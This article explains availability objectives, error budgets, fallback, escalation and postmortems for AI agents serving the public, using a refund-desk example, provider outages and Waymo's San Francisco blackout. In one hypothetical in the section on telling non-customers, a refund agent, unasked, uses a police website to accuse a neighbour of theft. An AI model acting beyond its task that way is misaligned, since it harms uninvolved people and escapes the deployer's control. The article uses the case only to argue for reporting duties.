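# Availability, fallback and escalation obligations for AI agents serving the public

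## Availability, degradation and handoff: the terms engineers use

An AI agent is an AI system that deals with others on behalf of an organisation or person, by talking, deciding or transacting, without a human approving each step. Companies and public bodies use agents to answer customers, pay refunds, trade, drive cars and sort patients by urgency. Availability, fallback and escalation obligations are the duties an organisation has, or arguably ought to have, to the people its agent deals with when the agent stops working, performs worse than before, or meets a case it cannot settle. Some of these duties come from statutes and contracts. Many exist only as engineering practice, and most of the vocabulary comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline Google developed to keep online services working to a stated standard.

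Suppose a customer has returned a faulty coffee grinder to an online shop and wants her €140 back. Her request goes first to an AI agent. The shop is the deployer, the organisation responsible for the agent. The company that supplies the underlying AI model is the provider. The customer is a counterparty, a term that also covers people who never bought anything from the deployer, such as a driver who shares the road with a robotaxi.

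The customer's refund can go wrong in at least four ways. The agent may stop answering. It may keep answering, but worse than last month, applying the wrong returns policy and refusing money the shop owes her, with nothing on the screen to show the change (silent degradation). It may tell her the money will arrive by Friday when no system has recorded the promise and no payment is under way. This is a commitment, meaning a promise, quote, booking or trade on which someone else may rely. Or it may keep apologising and asking for her order number without ever passing her to a person. Most monitoring screens would show only the first of these failures as an outage.

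### Indicators, objectives, agreements and budgets

Google's *AI in SRE* maintains that the company's older reliability concepts are still the industry standard now that AI is used in operations. The basic one, in Google's *Service Level Objectives*, is the service level indicator (SLI), a carefully defined number that measures some aspect of a service, such as how long a reply takes. Google's *Implementing SLOs* recommends writing it as good events divided by all events, so that 0% means nothing works and 100% means nothing is broken. For the refund desk, an indicator might be the share of customer messages that get a reply within ten seconds. If the shop measures this from server logs, it will miss messages that never reached the server. Code running on the customer's phone would catch those failures but costs more to build.

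A service level objective (SLO) is a target for an indicator over a period, such as 99.9% of messages answered within ten seconds over 30 days. A service level agreement (SLA) is a contract with users that attaches consequences to the target, usually a rebate or a penalty. People often confuse the two. Google suggests telling them apart by asking what happens if the service misses the target. If nothing in particular happens, the target is an SLO, even if it is sold as an SLA.

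Google advises against an availability objective of 100%. Components and customers' own connections fail, and changes are the most common source of outages, so a team that may never cause a failure can never update anything. The gap between 100% and the objective is the error budget, the amount of failure the team allows itself. Over thirty days, or 43,200 minutes, an objective of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, while 99.5% allows 216 minutes, the 3.6 hours given in Google's *Availability Table*.

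Minutes are only one way to count. Google's *Embracing Risk* prefers requests, because a service spread across the world is almost always up somewhere. The same percentages then turn into people. If the shop's agent handles 50,000 refund conversations a month (an invented but modest figure), the budgets look like this:

| Objective | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Failed conversations allowed in 50,000 |
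|---|---|---|
| 99% | 7.2 hours | 500 |
| 99.5% | 3.6 hours | 250 |
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 50 |

Counting conversations also makes an outage in the week after Christmas cost more than one at four in the morning, as it should.

Developers may release new versions while some of the error budget is left. When it runs out, Google halts releases and puts the effort into testing and repair. A single outage that causes 1,500 errors uses up half of a 3,000-error budget. Agreeing on the number in advance is meant to settle a long-running dispute between developers, who want to release new versions, and reliability engineers, who want to avoid outages.

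An agent rarely runs without relying on other services, and their failures reduce its availability. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) write in *The Calculus of Service Availability* that a service is only as available as the sum of its dependencies. Suppose the refund agent needs the provider's model, the shop's order database and a payment system, each of which is up 99.9% of the time and fails independently. All three are up together 0.999³ of the time, or about 99.7%, which leaves some 2 hours and 10 minutes of failure a month even if the shop makes no mistakes.

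### Up and wrong

Uptime is a poor measure for an agent, though it is tolerable for a web page. Google teaches the method with the example of a mobile phone game, in which every response counts as a success unless it has a server error code. An agent that politely refuses a valid refund returns no error code, so the shop could report 100% availability for a month in which every refund decision was wrong.

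Google says correctness matters for all systems, but adds that it is often a property of the data and so usually not the reliability engineers' job. That division of responsibility is hard to defend for an agent, because its answers are the service. Google's thinking has also changed. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) has a chapter on safety engineering that examines major outages in which no component fails. The chapter opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them.

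Engineers can adapt the error budget to AI agents by changing what counts against it. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes a budget B = (1 − SLO) × N, where N is the number of decisions the agent makes. Ordinary failures count against B, as do invented actions, policy breaches, steps outside the agent's remit and cost overruns. With an SLO of 99%, a shop whose agent makes 50,000 refund decisions may get 500 wrong. As the budget shrinks, more decisions go to human review, and when it runs out, the shop stops expanding what the agent may do on its own.

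The weakness is that someone has to find out which decisions were wrong. Google describes two methods for checking data pipelines that would also work fairly well here. The shop can give the agent test refund requests whose correct outcome it already knows, or have staff decide a random sample of real cases again from scratch. The test cases must resemble real ones, but the people writing them are unlikely to think of customers' more unusual requests.

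Three indicators would tell the shop more than uptime does:

- *Correct resolution*: the share of cases that the agent settled rightly and that did not come back.
- *Time to reach a person*: how long a customer waits between needing a human and getting a reply from one.
- *Promises kept*: the share of commitments that the shop carried out by the date the agent gave.

Average waiting times are misleading. If 95 customers out of 100 reach a person in one minute and five wait two hours, the average is about seven minutes, a wait that none of them had. Google's remedy is to set targets at percentiles, for instance that 99% of customers wait less than some stated time. Google's standard indicators don't include a measure of promises kept. The nearest is durability, the share of stored records that the system can still read back later. The comparison holds only if the promise was recorded, because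 a shop can't count broken promises unless it logs each promise when the agent makes it.

Indicators of service quality can disagree widely, as a field experiment on Taobao, the Chinese shopping platform owned by Alibaba, shows. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. Of the workers, 302 supervised an agent that handled standardised cases while they dealt with the rest themselves; the other 345 handled everything. The agent made the average chat shorter and had little effect on the share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days, but ratings for the chats it was eligible to take fell substantially. A manager who tracked only one of these measures could have misjudged the deployment. The model behind the agent is more than two years old, so the size of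 the drop is little guide to agents on sale today, but the disagreement between the measures is more likely to last. Across the whole data set, 43% of chats led to a repeat contact within the week, so a closed chat was very weak evidence of a solved problem. Customers rated only 17% of chats, so ratings alone leave out most of them.

Contracts lag further behind. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) reported that no formal language existed for writing service level agreements for AI agents, partly because there was no agreed definition of quality for an agent. The language it proposes adds terms such as autonomy (how often the agent must ask the user for input) and a measure of drift, which is an indicator's average over the latest window minus its average over the previous one. If correct resolution was 96% last week and is 91% this week, the drift is minus five points, which can trigger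 an alarm even though the agent never went down. A decline of half a point a week would be missed because the change between windows is always small, but it also adds up to five points after ten weeks, so a shop needs a fixed minimum as well.

### Failover, fallback and graceful degradation

Engineers use different terms for what the shop can do when its agent fails or is overloaded. AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, by the Amazon engineer Jacob Gabrielson, defines failover as performing the activity again on a different copy of the same system. For example, the shop's messages could go to a second data centre that runs the same agent. Fallback uses a different mechanism to reach the same result, such as a form and a callback in place of the chat window. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes graceful degradation as keeping the service running by deliberately doing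 less work per request. A search engine under strain might search only part of its data, and the refund agent might go on explaining return deadlines but stop deciding individual claims until the load drops.

Gabrielson has a bleak view of fallback. When an airport's display boards go out, he observes, staff have to write the flights on whiteboards because passengers still need their gates, but the whiteboards are hard to read, hard to keep current and prone to error. Amazon almost never uses fallback in its own systems, and an outage from around 2001 explains why. The retail site showed shipping speeds from a cache, a store of recent answers held close to the web servers. If the cache failed, the servers queried the main database directly. That worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, every web server queried the database at once, and the database locked up.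 This took down the whole website, and because the warehouses used the same database, Amazon's fulfilment centres stopped worldwide.

When one event disables both a system and its backup, engineers call it a common-cause failure. A shop risks this if its backup agent runs on the same provider's model as its main agent.

Gabrielson recommends using the backup all the time in live operation, so that it becomes a second main route and the fallback becomes failover. Google similarly warns that code paths nobody uses often don't work. For a refund desk, the equivalent is to send some share of ordinary customers to the callback team every day, whether or not the agent is up. AWS's later guidance on AI agents, *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, is less strict about this than Gabrielson, its own engineer, was. It recommends fallback chains, from an alternative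 tool to a reduced service to a person, and from a strong model to a cheaper one. It also calls for quarterly drills, but in test environments, where they won't show whether anyone picks up the phone.

The same guidance is stricter than common practice in one respect. It lists fallbacks that silently lower quality as a design error and recommends that each fallback notify users when quality drops. For the customer with the coffee grinder, that notice is the main difference between graceful and silent degradation. If she knows the agent is running in a reduced mode, she can wait a day before accepting its refusal.

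### Escalation, handoff and the postmortem

Escalation is the decision that a matter must pass from the agent to a person with more authority or skill. For example, an agent finds that the returns policy doesn't cover a grinder that broke in the post, so it stops trying to decide the case. Handoff is the transfer itself, in which a named person or queue takes over the matter with its history. In this example, a refund clerk opens the case, reads what has happened and writes to the customer.

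AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation* lists three triggers for escalating to a human: low confidence, high stakes and exhausted retries. The looping refund agent lacks the third trigger. AWS also describes a loop that is harder to spot, in which two agents wait for each other indefinitely while each operation looks healthy. It recommends a time limit that automatically reassigns the task or alerts a person.

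*SCOPE* (2026), which turns written company policies into automatic checks, accepts three things as escalation: a live transfer, a ticket that a human specialist will handle, or a statement that a human will be in touch. Giving the customer a phone number, an email address or a link to the general support page does not count. Excluding phone numbers is usefully strict, but the standard is lenient about promises. The check covers only the agent's reply, so "a colleague will contact you" passes whether or not any colleague does.

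Google has a much stricter rule for its own staff. During an outage, one person, the incident commander, is in charge. When the commander's shift ends, Google's *Managing Incidents* requires them to say explicitly that they are handing over, stay on the call until the successor firmly acknowledges it, and tell everyone else who is now in charge. Under that rule, a ticket in a queue that nobody reads has been escalated but not handed off, because nobody has acknowledged it.

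The person who takes over also needs context. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the minimum an agent should hand over: the original request word for word, what the agent has tried and the current status, why it escalated, the saved state from which work can resume, and a suggested next step, labelled as a suggestion. The list has no separate entry for promises already made to the customer. This is a serious gap for refunds, because a clerk who does not know that the agent promised payment by Friday may tell the customer something different. Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce send the conversation history, and Intercom Fin can add a summary, but *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) found no evidence that any of these products checks whether the person receiving the context has understood it.

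The timing of a handoff matters as much as the paperwork. In the Taobao experiment, Wang and colleagues found that human takeover preserved service quality when the agent had met a problem beyond its ability, but worked less well when the system escalated because the customer was already frustrated. In the latter chats, workers sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Alibaba paid them by volume for such chats, whoever resolved the issue, so they had little reason to spend longer with an angry customer. Supervisors who stepped in earlier, on their own judgement, did better. A shop that measures "time to reach a person" only from the point when its agent stops trying to resolve the issue will therefore leave out the earlier part of the wait, which is what harms service.

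After a failure, engineers write a blameless postmortem, which records the incident, its effects, its causes and the planned repairs. They look for causes in systems and assume that everyone involved acted in good faith on what they knew. The refund shop's postmortem might record that the agent could state a payment date without creating a payment order, and leave out who configured it. Google's *Postmortem Culture* traces the practice to health care and avionics, where mistakes can kill and people who fear punishment hide them. One of Google's usual triggers for a postmortem is a monitoring failure, which generally means that a person found the problem first. A shop that learns about its broken promises from complaints meets that condition. Google circulates postmortems among its own engineers, but the practice doesn't include sending them to customers.

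### Who sets the standard

An obligation towards the customer can come from the law, a contract or the deployer's own engineers, and the same figure means something different in each case. The law binds the deployer whether or not it agreed, and can protect people who have no contract with it. Examples include a statute that caps the waiting time for a human and any right to a refund for faulty goods, which applies even when the agent is down.

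A service level agreement binds only those who signed it. For its paid office software, Google describes an external availability target of 99.9% per quarter, with penalties for missing it and a stricter internal target to make that less likely. Google Search has no such agreement because Google has not signed a contract with the public. The refund customer is usually in the same position as a Search user. If the model goes down, the provider's agreement may entitle the shop to a credit on its bill, but the customer is not a party to that agreement.

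The deployer sets its own engineering objective. In Google's account, product managers, developers and the team that runs the service must approve the objective, and they can also lower it. Google openly allows this and has decent reasons. Each additional nine costs more and benefits users less, and when Google bought YouTube in 2006, it chose a lower target than for its business products because new features mattered more. A team that struggles to launch features may loosen the objective to gain error budget. In its decision table, Google also recommends loosening the objective when a service misses it but customers are satisfied, though not when they are unhappy. But satisfaction across 50,000 conversations can stay high while 250 people go without their money. A shop that has missed 99.9% for three quarters can meet its objective in the fourth by lowering it to 99.5%, and it doesn't have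 to tell the customer with the coffee grinder about the change.

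## AI model outages and unnoticed drops in quality

The refund shop can't meet its objective while the provider's model is down or giving worse answers than usual. Providers publish accounts of some of these incidents, and a deployer can learn a good deal about its risks from them, but not everything it needs to know.

### OpenAI's outage of 23 July 2026

For nearly seven hours on 23 July 2026, some users got errors from OpenAI's ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the company's API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. OpenAI (2026) later explained that an infrastructure supplier was doing routine network maintenance when its maintenance system wrongly extended the work to devices that carried traffic in and out of whole regions. This removed network routes, so OpenAI's services could no longer reach other services they depended on.

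The trouble started at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI's engineers began moving traffic away from the affected region about 65 minutes later, and the supplier had undone its change by about 11:26. Then the supplier's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, switched on in other regions and dropped traffic there. OpenAI didn't explain what set them off, but it may have been the recovery itself, because a rush of returning users can look much like an attack. Service fully recovered at about 2:26 p.m.

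OpenAI said only that "some users" had been cut off, but it gave figures for an outage on 10 June 2025, when a routine operating system update disconnected many of its servers from the network. It put the peak error rate at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for the API. The worst six hours began at 2 a.m. in California, which is 11 a.m. in Berlin. A 25% error rate can affect more than 25% of an agent's conversations, because each conversation may need several calls to the model. If a refund conversation needs ten calls, each call fails independently a quarter of the time, and nothing retries, only about 6% of conversations finish without an error (0.75¹⁰).

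The other incidents that OpenAI reported in 2026 also began with a change to a working system. On 4 March, a scheduling system carried out a large batch of queued infrastructure actions at once, which reduced model capacity for about 30 minutes. On 14 July, a routing change sent ChatGPT's web traffic to too small a part of the available capacity, and recovery took about 40 minutes. On 25 July, a configuration update stopped an internal service from fetching user data, so logins failed. OpenAI's engineers reversed the update after 51 minutes and tried to block it, but an undetected bug kept the block from working. An automatic deployment then applied the update again, causing another 34 minutes of errors.

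A status page may list an outage as resolved while people are still waiting for the service. On 13 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) warned that Claude's scheduled tasks could run more than two hours late and that it had skipped some runs. It marked the incident as resolved five minutes later.

### How much downtime providers report

Anthropic reported that its API's uptime over the previous 90 days was 99.17% as of 10 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and 99.46% as of 26 August (Anthropic, 2026). Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cited a lower figure, about 99.05%, for the 90 days to late April and judged it substandard for business software. OpenAI (2026) reported much higher uptime for December 2025 to March 2026.

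| Service | Period | Reported uptime | Downtime per 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | to late April 2026 | 99.05% | 20.5 hours |
| Claude API | to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| Claude API | to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| claude.ai | to 10 June 2026 | 98.82% | 25.5 hours |
| claude.ai | to 26 August 2026 | 99.36% | 13.8 hours |
| OpenAI APIs | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |
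| ChatGPT | December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 hours |

The table is a poor basis for ranking providers because the periods differ and OpenAI averages over all subscription tiers, models and types of error. OpenAI warns that individual customers' availability may differ. Its API disruption of 4 March lasted about 30 minutes, more than twice the 13 minutes in the table. If the reporting period includes that day, OpenAI must be counting a partial failure as much less than full downtime. That method is defensible, but it would understate the disruption for customers whose requests failed.

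Counting open incidents gives a very different result. Pingoru's *OpenAI Outage History* (2026) found at least one OpenAI incident open during 58% of the hours in July 2026 and 9% of those in August. This count includes minor faults, such as billing errors, so it greatly overstates downtime. Neither measure shows what share of the refund shop's own requests failed, so the shop has to record that itself.

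### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

None of these figures includes unnoticed drops in quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, gives an unusually detailed account of three bugs that made Claude's answers worse during August and early September while the service stayed up. The affected models are now old, but the bugs were in the systems that run the models, and newer models also need servers, routing and compilers.

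The longest-lasting bug affected routing. From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a coming version with a much larger context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. At first this happened to 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread load across its servers unintentionally increased the number, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. A customer who doubted an answer about a refund and asked again in the same chat would therefore probably have reached the same wrong server.

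A fault that affects a small share of requests can still affect many users. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. At the initial rate of 0.8%, and assuming each request is routed independently, someone who sends 50 requests has about a one in three chance of at least one misrouting (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%). The refund shop might not have reacted to such a fault, because its 99% objective allows 500 errors in 50,000 conversations. If each misrouted conversation led to one wrong decision, a 0.8% rate would cause 400.

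The second bug, which corrupted text, began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then choosing one. The faulty configuration occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

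The third bug appeared after Anthropic removed a workaround from its TPU code. The company had added the workaround in December 2024, after finding that the code sometimes dropped the most probable token. This happened because some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. In August 2025 engineers rewrote the code to fix this mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut that finds the most probable tokens approximately. For certain configurations, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It has since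 replaced the shortcut with the exact calculation, which is slightly less efficient. It did not report what share of requests either TPU bug affected.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and initial releases to a small group didn't catch any of these bugs. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which helped to hide them from the evaluations. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Each bug also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. The complaints began in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load change.

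The company also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Suppose the refund agent normally gets 2% of test cases wrong and a new fault raises this to 2.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the shop would need about 2,000 test cases. With only 100 cases, errors would typically rise from two to three, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

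Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live servers. It added a test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating complaints without giving up privacy. It said it still needs users to report bad answers, which programmers can do because they see when their code doesn't run, but a customer who is politely but wrongly refused a refund has nothing to compare the answer with.

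Customers learned of the bugs late. On 9 September the programmer Simon Willison (2025) relayed on his blog Anthropic's notice that a bug had degraded "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests between 5 August and 4 September. The notice came five weeks after the misrouting began and five days after Anthropic deployed its main fix. In *Model output quality* (2025), the running notice on its status page, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September and linked to the full postmortem, which included the 16% peak, on 17 September. A shop that had refused a refund in mid-August would have had no reason to reopen the case for about a month.

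### How failures combine

If the refund agent's model is up 99.5% of the time, close to Anthropic's August figure, and its order database and payment system are each up 99.9% of the time, all three are up 0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.3% of the time, with about five hours of downtime in a 30-day month. Real agents often depend on more services. In November 2026, the tools that connect Claude to Microsoft 365 returned errors for many mail, calendar and search requests for more than 24 hours. Anthropic traced the fault to Microsoft. An agent that settles refunds by email could have been useless that day even if its model was working normally.

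A spare model helps because the agent can work as long as one of the two is up. If both have 99.5% uptime and fail independently, they are down together 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about one minute a month. But that figure depends heavily on the word "independently". Engineers often write the share of failures with a common cause as β. If each model is down a fraction q of the time, both are down for

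βq + ((1 − β)q)²

of the time. The left-hand term is the shared failures, and the squared term is the coincidences. With q at 0.5%, the results for a 30-day month are:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Time with both models down |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 minute |
| 1% | 3 minutes |
| 10% | 22 minutes |
| 50% | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 100% | 3 hours 36 minutes |

Even at 10%, the spare is well worth having, because it cuts the refund desk's total downtime from five hours a month to about 1 hour 50 minutes. Most of that comes from the database and the payment system. A third model would do almost nothing about the remaining 22 minutes if it relied on the same network supplier as the other two. The shop would do better to find out what its providers share, though this can be hard to see from outside. For example, Anthropic attributed an outage of about three hours on 18 November 2025 to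 a third-party vendor, according to the outage tracker IsDown's record, *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025).

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure issue and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the incident records and found that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. That figure may be too high. It matches the time from the start of OpenAI's fault to the end of Anthropic's, but OpenAI said it had applied a fix after 34 minutes, though it later recorded another period of errors.

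Even 34 minutes is far more than chance would produce. Three independent services with 99.5% uptime would all be down together for about four seconds a year, so 34 minutes is about 500 years' worth. Nobody has confirmed a common cause, and as Ticong points out, the timing alone can't establish one. SpaceXAI did apologise to its "impacted compute partners", so the Memphis outage affected other companies' work. Failures could also be linked between providers that don't share a building, because they may all be making changes during American office hours, or users locked out of one chatbot may be overloading the next. A deployer that multiplies the published uptime figures together is therefore probably promising its customers too much.

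### Switching to another model

Besides a second contract, the shop needs several things for a working backup: software that detects a failure and redirects the agent's requests, a login with the other provider, and permission for the new model to use the order database. Ticong suggests testing this setup by temporarily taking the main model out of a workflow. Staff should then be able to finish the same task without asking for access, rewriting prompts or waiting for engineers.

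The new model will also behave differently. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips and has to check every infrastructure change to keep the answers equivalent. When it repaired a shortcut Claude used to select tokens, it warned that a few users might need to readjust one of their settings. If repairing the same model can have that effect, a shop can hardly expect its instructions to work unchanged on another company's model. For example, the shop may have spent months testing how one model interprets "be generous with loyal customers", but the new model may start approving every claim. The new model also needs the record of the conversation so far, including any promises already made to the customer.

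Many cloud companies sell access to the same models, so a business can use another cloud as a fallback without changing models. In August 2025, these companies' customers largely escaped Anthropic's bugs. The two TPU bugs didn't affect third-party platforms. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, against 16% overall, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A business that switched clouds would have kept the model behaviour it had tested and avoided most of the faults. But it would first have had to notice the problem, because automatic failover normally reacts to errors and timeouts, and a drop in quality may cause neither.

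Sudden load is a further problem, because many deployers may switch at the same moment. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes how this kind of overload can outlast its cause (Brooker, 2021). A spike in traffic makes queues grow until replies arrive after the software that requested them has stopped waiting. That software sends new requests, while the servers keep working at full speed on replies that will go unused. The service is running but does no useful work, and it can stay that way until someone intervenes. Brooker (2022) argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that overload often triggers retries, which add to the overload. If the refund agent retries each failed request three times, it sends a struggling provider up to four times the normal traffic.

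### The case against fallback

In a December 2019 article for AWS, Jacob Gabrielson gives reasons to doubt that a fallback, as opposed to failover between equal copies, is worth building. A fallback is hard to test because engineers can't easily reproduce the emergency it is meant for. It can also fail, and it may add load when the system is least able to handle it. Its bugs can stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works. He also questions the fallback in Amazon's outage of around 2001, which bypassed the cache and went straight to the database. If that was more reliable than using the cache, he asks, why have a cache? Without the fallback, shoppers would have lost only the shipping-speed information, not the whole site.

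OpenAI's incidents of July 2026 fit his argument well, although neither involved a fallback as he strictly defines it. The supplier's attack defences, which are normally inactive, added about three hours to the outage of 23 July. Two days later, engineers needed their deployment block and only then found out that it was faulty.

The alternatives AWS prefers include making the main system more reliable, returning an error so that the requesting program can try again later, and sending data out before anyone needs it. For example, Amazon's servers receive login credentials in advance that stay valid for many hours, so a short failure of the system that issues them does no harm. The refund shop could similarly put a returns label and the refund deadline in every order confirmation, so that customers would need the agent less often.

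However, returning an error serves the public poorly. A program can wait and retry all night without harm, but the customer with the broken coffee grinder may have a deadline, and she can't tell whether the shop has registered her claim. Gabrielson concedes part of this when he calls the airport's whiteboards necessary.

His strongest example also depends on the backup adding load to a database that the rest of the business needed. A form and a callback list don't use the model, so a model outage can't take them down in the same way, but they can still receive more requests than the clerks can quickly handle. At 50,000 conversations a month, a five-hour outage leaves about 350 customers waiting. At 20 minutes each, that is more than 110 hours of work, so a callback within three days is a more credible offer than an immediate transfer.

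To follow Gabrielson's advice to keep a backup in constant use, the shop could give a second model a tenth of ordinary refund conversations every day. It would soon see where the two models disagree, though for a while customers with identical claims might get different answers. Handling a tenth of the traffic doesn't prove that the second model can handle all of it. ilert's *Postmortem Library* concludes from another OpenAI failure of July 2026 that the remaining capacity must be shown to carry the full load. The shop therefore also needs to switch all traffic to the second model now and then, preferably at a quiet hour. After 23 July, OpenAI similarly promised to extend failover between regions in its own systems and to test it more.

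### What postmortems leave out

Blameless postmortems help engineers. Anthropic's account of the compiler bug could save another company weeks of work, and OpenAI's July reports each end with a list of planned repairs. But providers decide for themselves how much to publish. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail. *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (Anthropic, 2026) has a three-sentence postmortem of a disruption on 26 and 27 March 2026. It attributed the disruption to worsening network performance, but didn't explain why performance had worsened or what the company would change.

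OpenAI's report on 23 July is much fuller but omits the supplier's name. Blameless reporting should protect engineers who make honest mistakes, but there is no obvious reason to extend that protection to a large infrastructure company. The omission also makes it harder for a shop to estimate β for its two models, because the shop needs to know whether both providers depend on the same network. The shop can only ask for that information, although a regulator of critical technology suppliers may be able to demand it.

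Providers also write these reports for their paying customers. Anthropic's postmortem gives percentages of requests but no way to identify the affected conversations, so a shop couldn't use it to find the customers it had wrongly refused. A deployer can partly make up for this by logging the time, model and platform for each decision. If a provider later announces a month of bad answers, the shop can review its refusals from that month.

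Publishing a detailed account of a fault can also expose a provider to liability. Anthropic wrote that the bugs "exposed critical gaps that we should have identified earlier". That admission is useful to engineers, but a claimant's lawyer can use it too. A provider that publishes three vague sentences runs much less risk, so liability discourages detailed reports. It would help to treat the facts separately from the analysis. Providers could be required to tell customers the dates, the affected models and the share of requests affected in every case, while explaining how their engineers missed the fault would stay voluntary. The facts may also support a claim, but without them the people who lost money can't know that they have one.

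### Telling people who are not customers

Some affected people have no reason to read a provider's status page. Suppose a customer tells a shop's refund agent that her parcel has vanished, and the agent, without being asked, uses a police website to name a neighbour as the thief. The shop only finds out two months later.

An availability monitor would count that report as a success because the form went through. The police and the neighbour most need to hear about the mistake, but the police have no contract with the shop or its provider and may not know that an AI agent wrote to them.

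A duty to report every stray click would send website operators too many notices, so there has to be a threshold. A sensible threshold is whether the agent left something the recipient might act on, such as a report, an order or a booking. The theft report meets it even if the police ignored the report, because the shop can't know that without asking them. A correction can be delayed while the company detects the error and again while it decides to contact the recipient. The company can detect errors sooner by logging everything its agents send to outsiders and checking the log daily. After that, it only has to decide to make contact, which should take days at most.

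The same test applies to smaller mistakes. If the refund agent sends a courier to the wrong address to collect a coffee grinder, the shop should tell the person who lives there before the courier arrives.

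## Too few people behind the machine: Waymo and Commonwealth Bank

An agent can work as its engineers intended and still fail the public because too few people are on duty to help it. This happened to Waymo, the robotaxi company, during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Someone who needed an ambulance that day, and who may never have used a robotaxi, waited an extra 40 minutes because a stalled Waymo car was in the way.

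### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of PG&E's customers in the city, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car that is unsure may first ask a remote assistant for confirmation. The assistant can tell the car the safest action but doesn't take over the driving, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

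Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, and that so many cars had requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. Cars still waiting for an answer stayed where they were, some of them in the middle of a junction.

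Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. Waymo pointed out that some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. The total doesn't show how long each stop lasted or where it happened.

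The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which draws on police, fire and emergency dispatch records. The two filings together give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic lights fail |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the street |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
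| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal and replies slow down |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher is still on hold about a car blocking the way to a fire |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service; city staff call again about the ambulance |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stalled cars |

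Waymo's hotline for emergency services also failed. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The average call lasted five minutes, but one lasted 53. According to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), Waymo said at a city hearing in March that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. This was a common-cause failure, because the same overload delayed both the cars and the people trying to move them.

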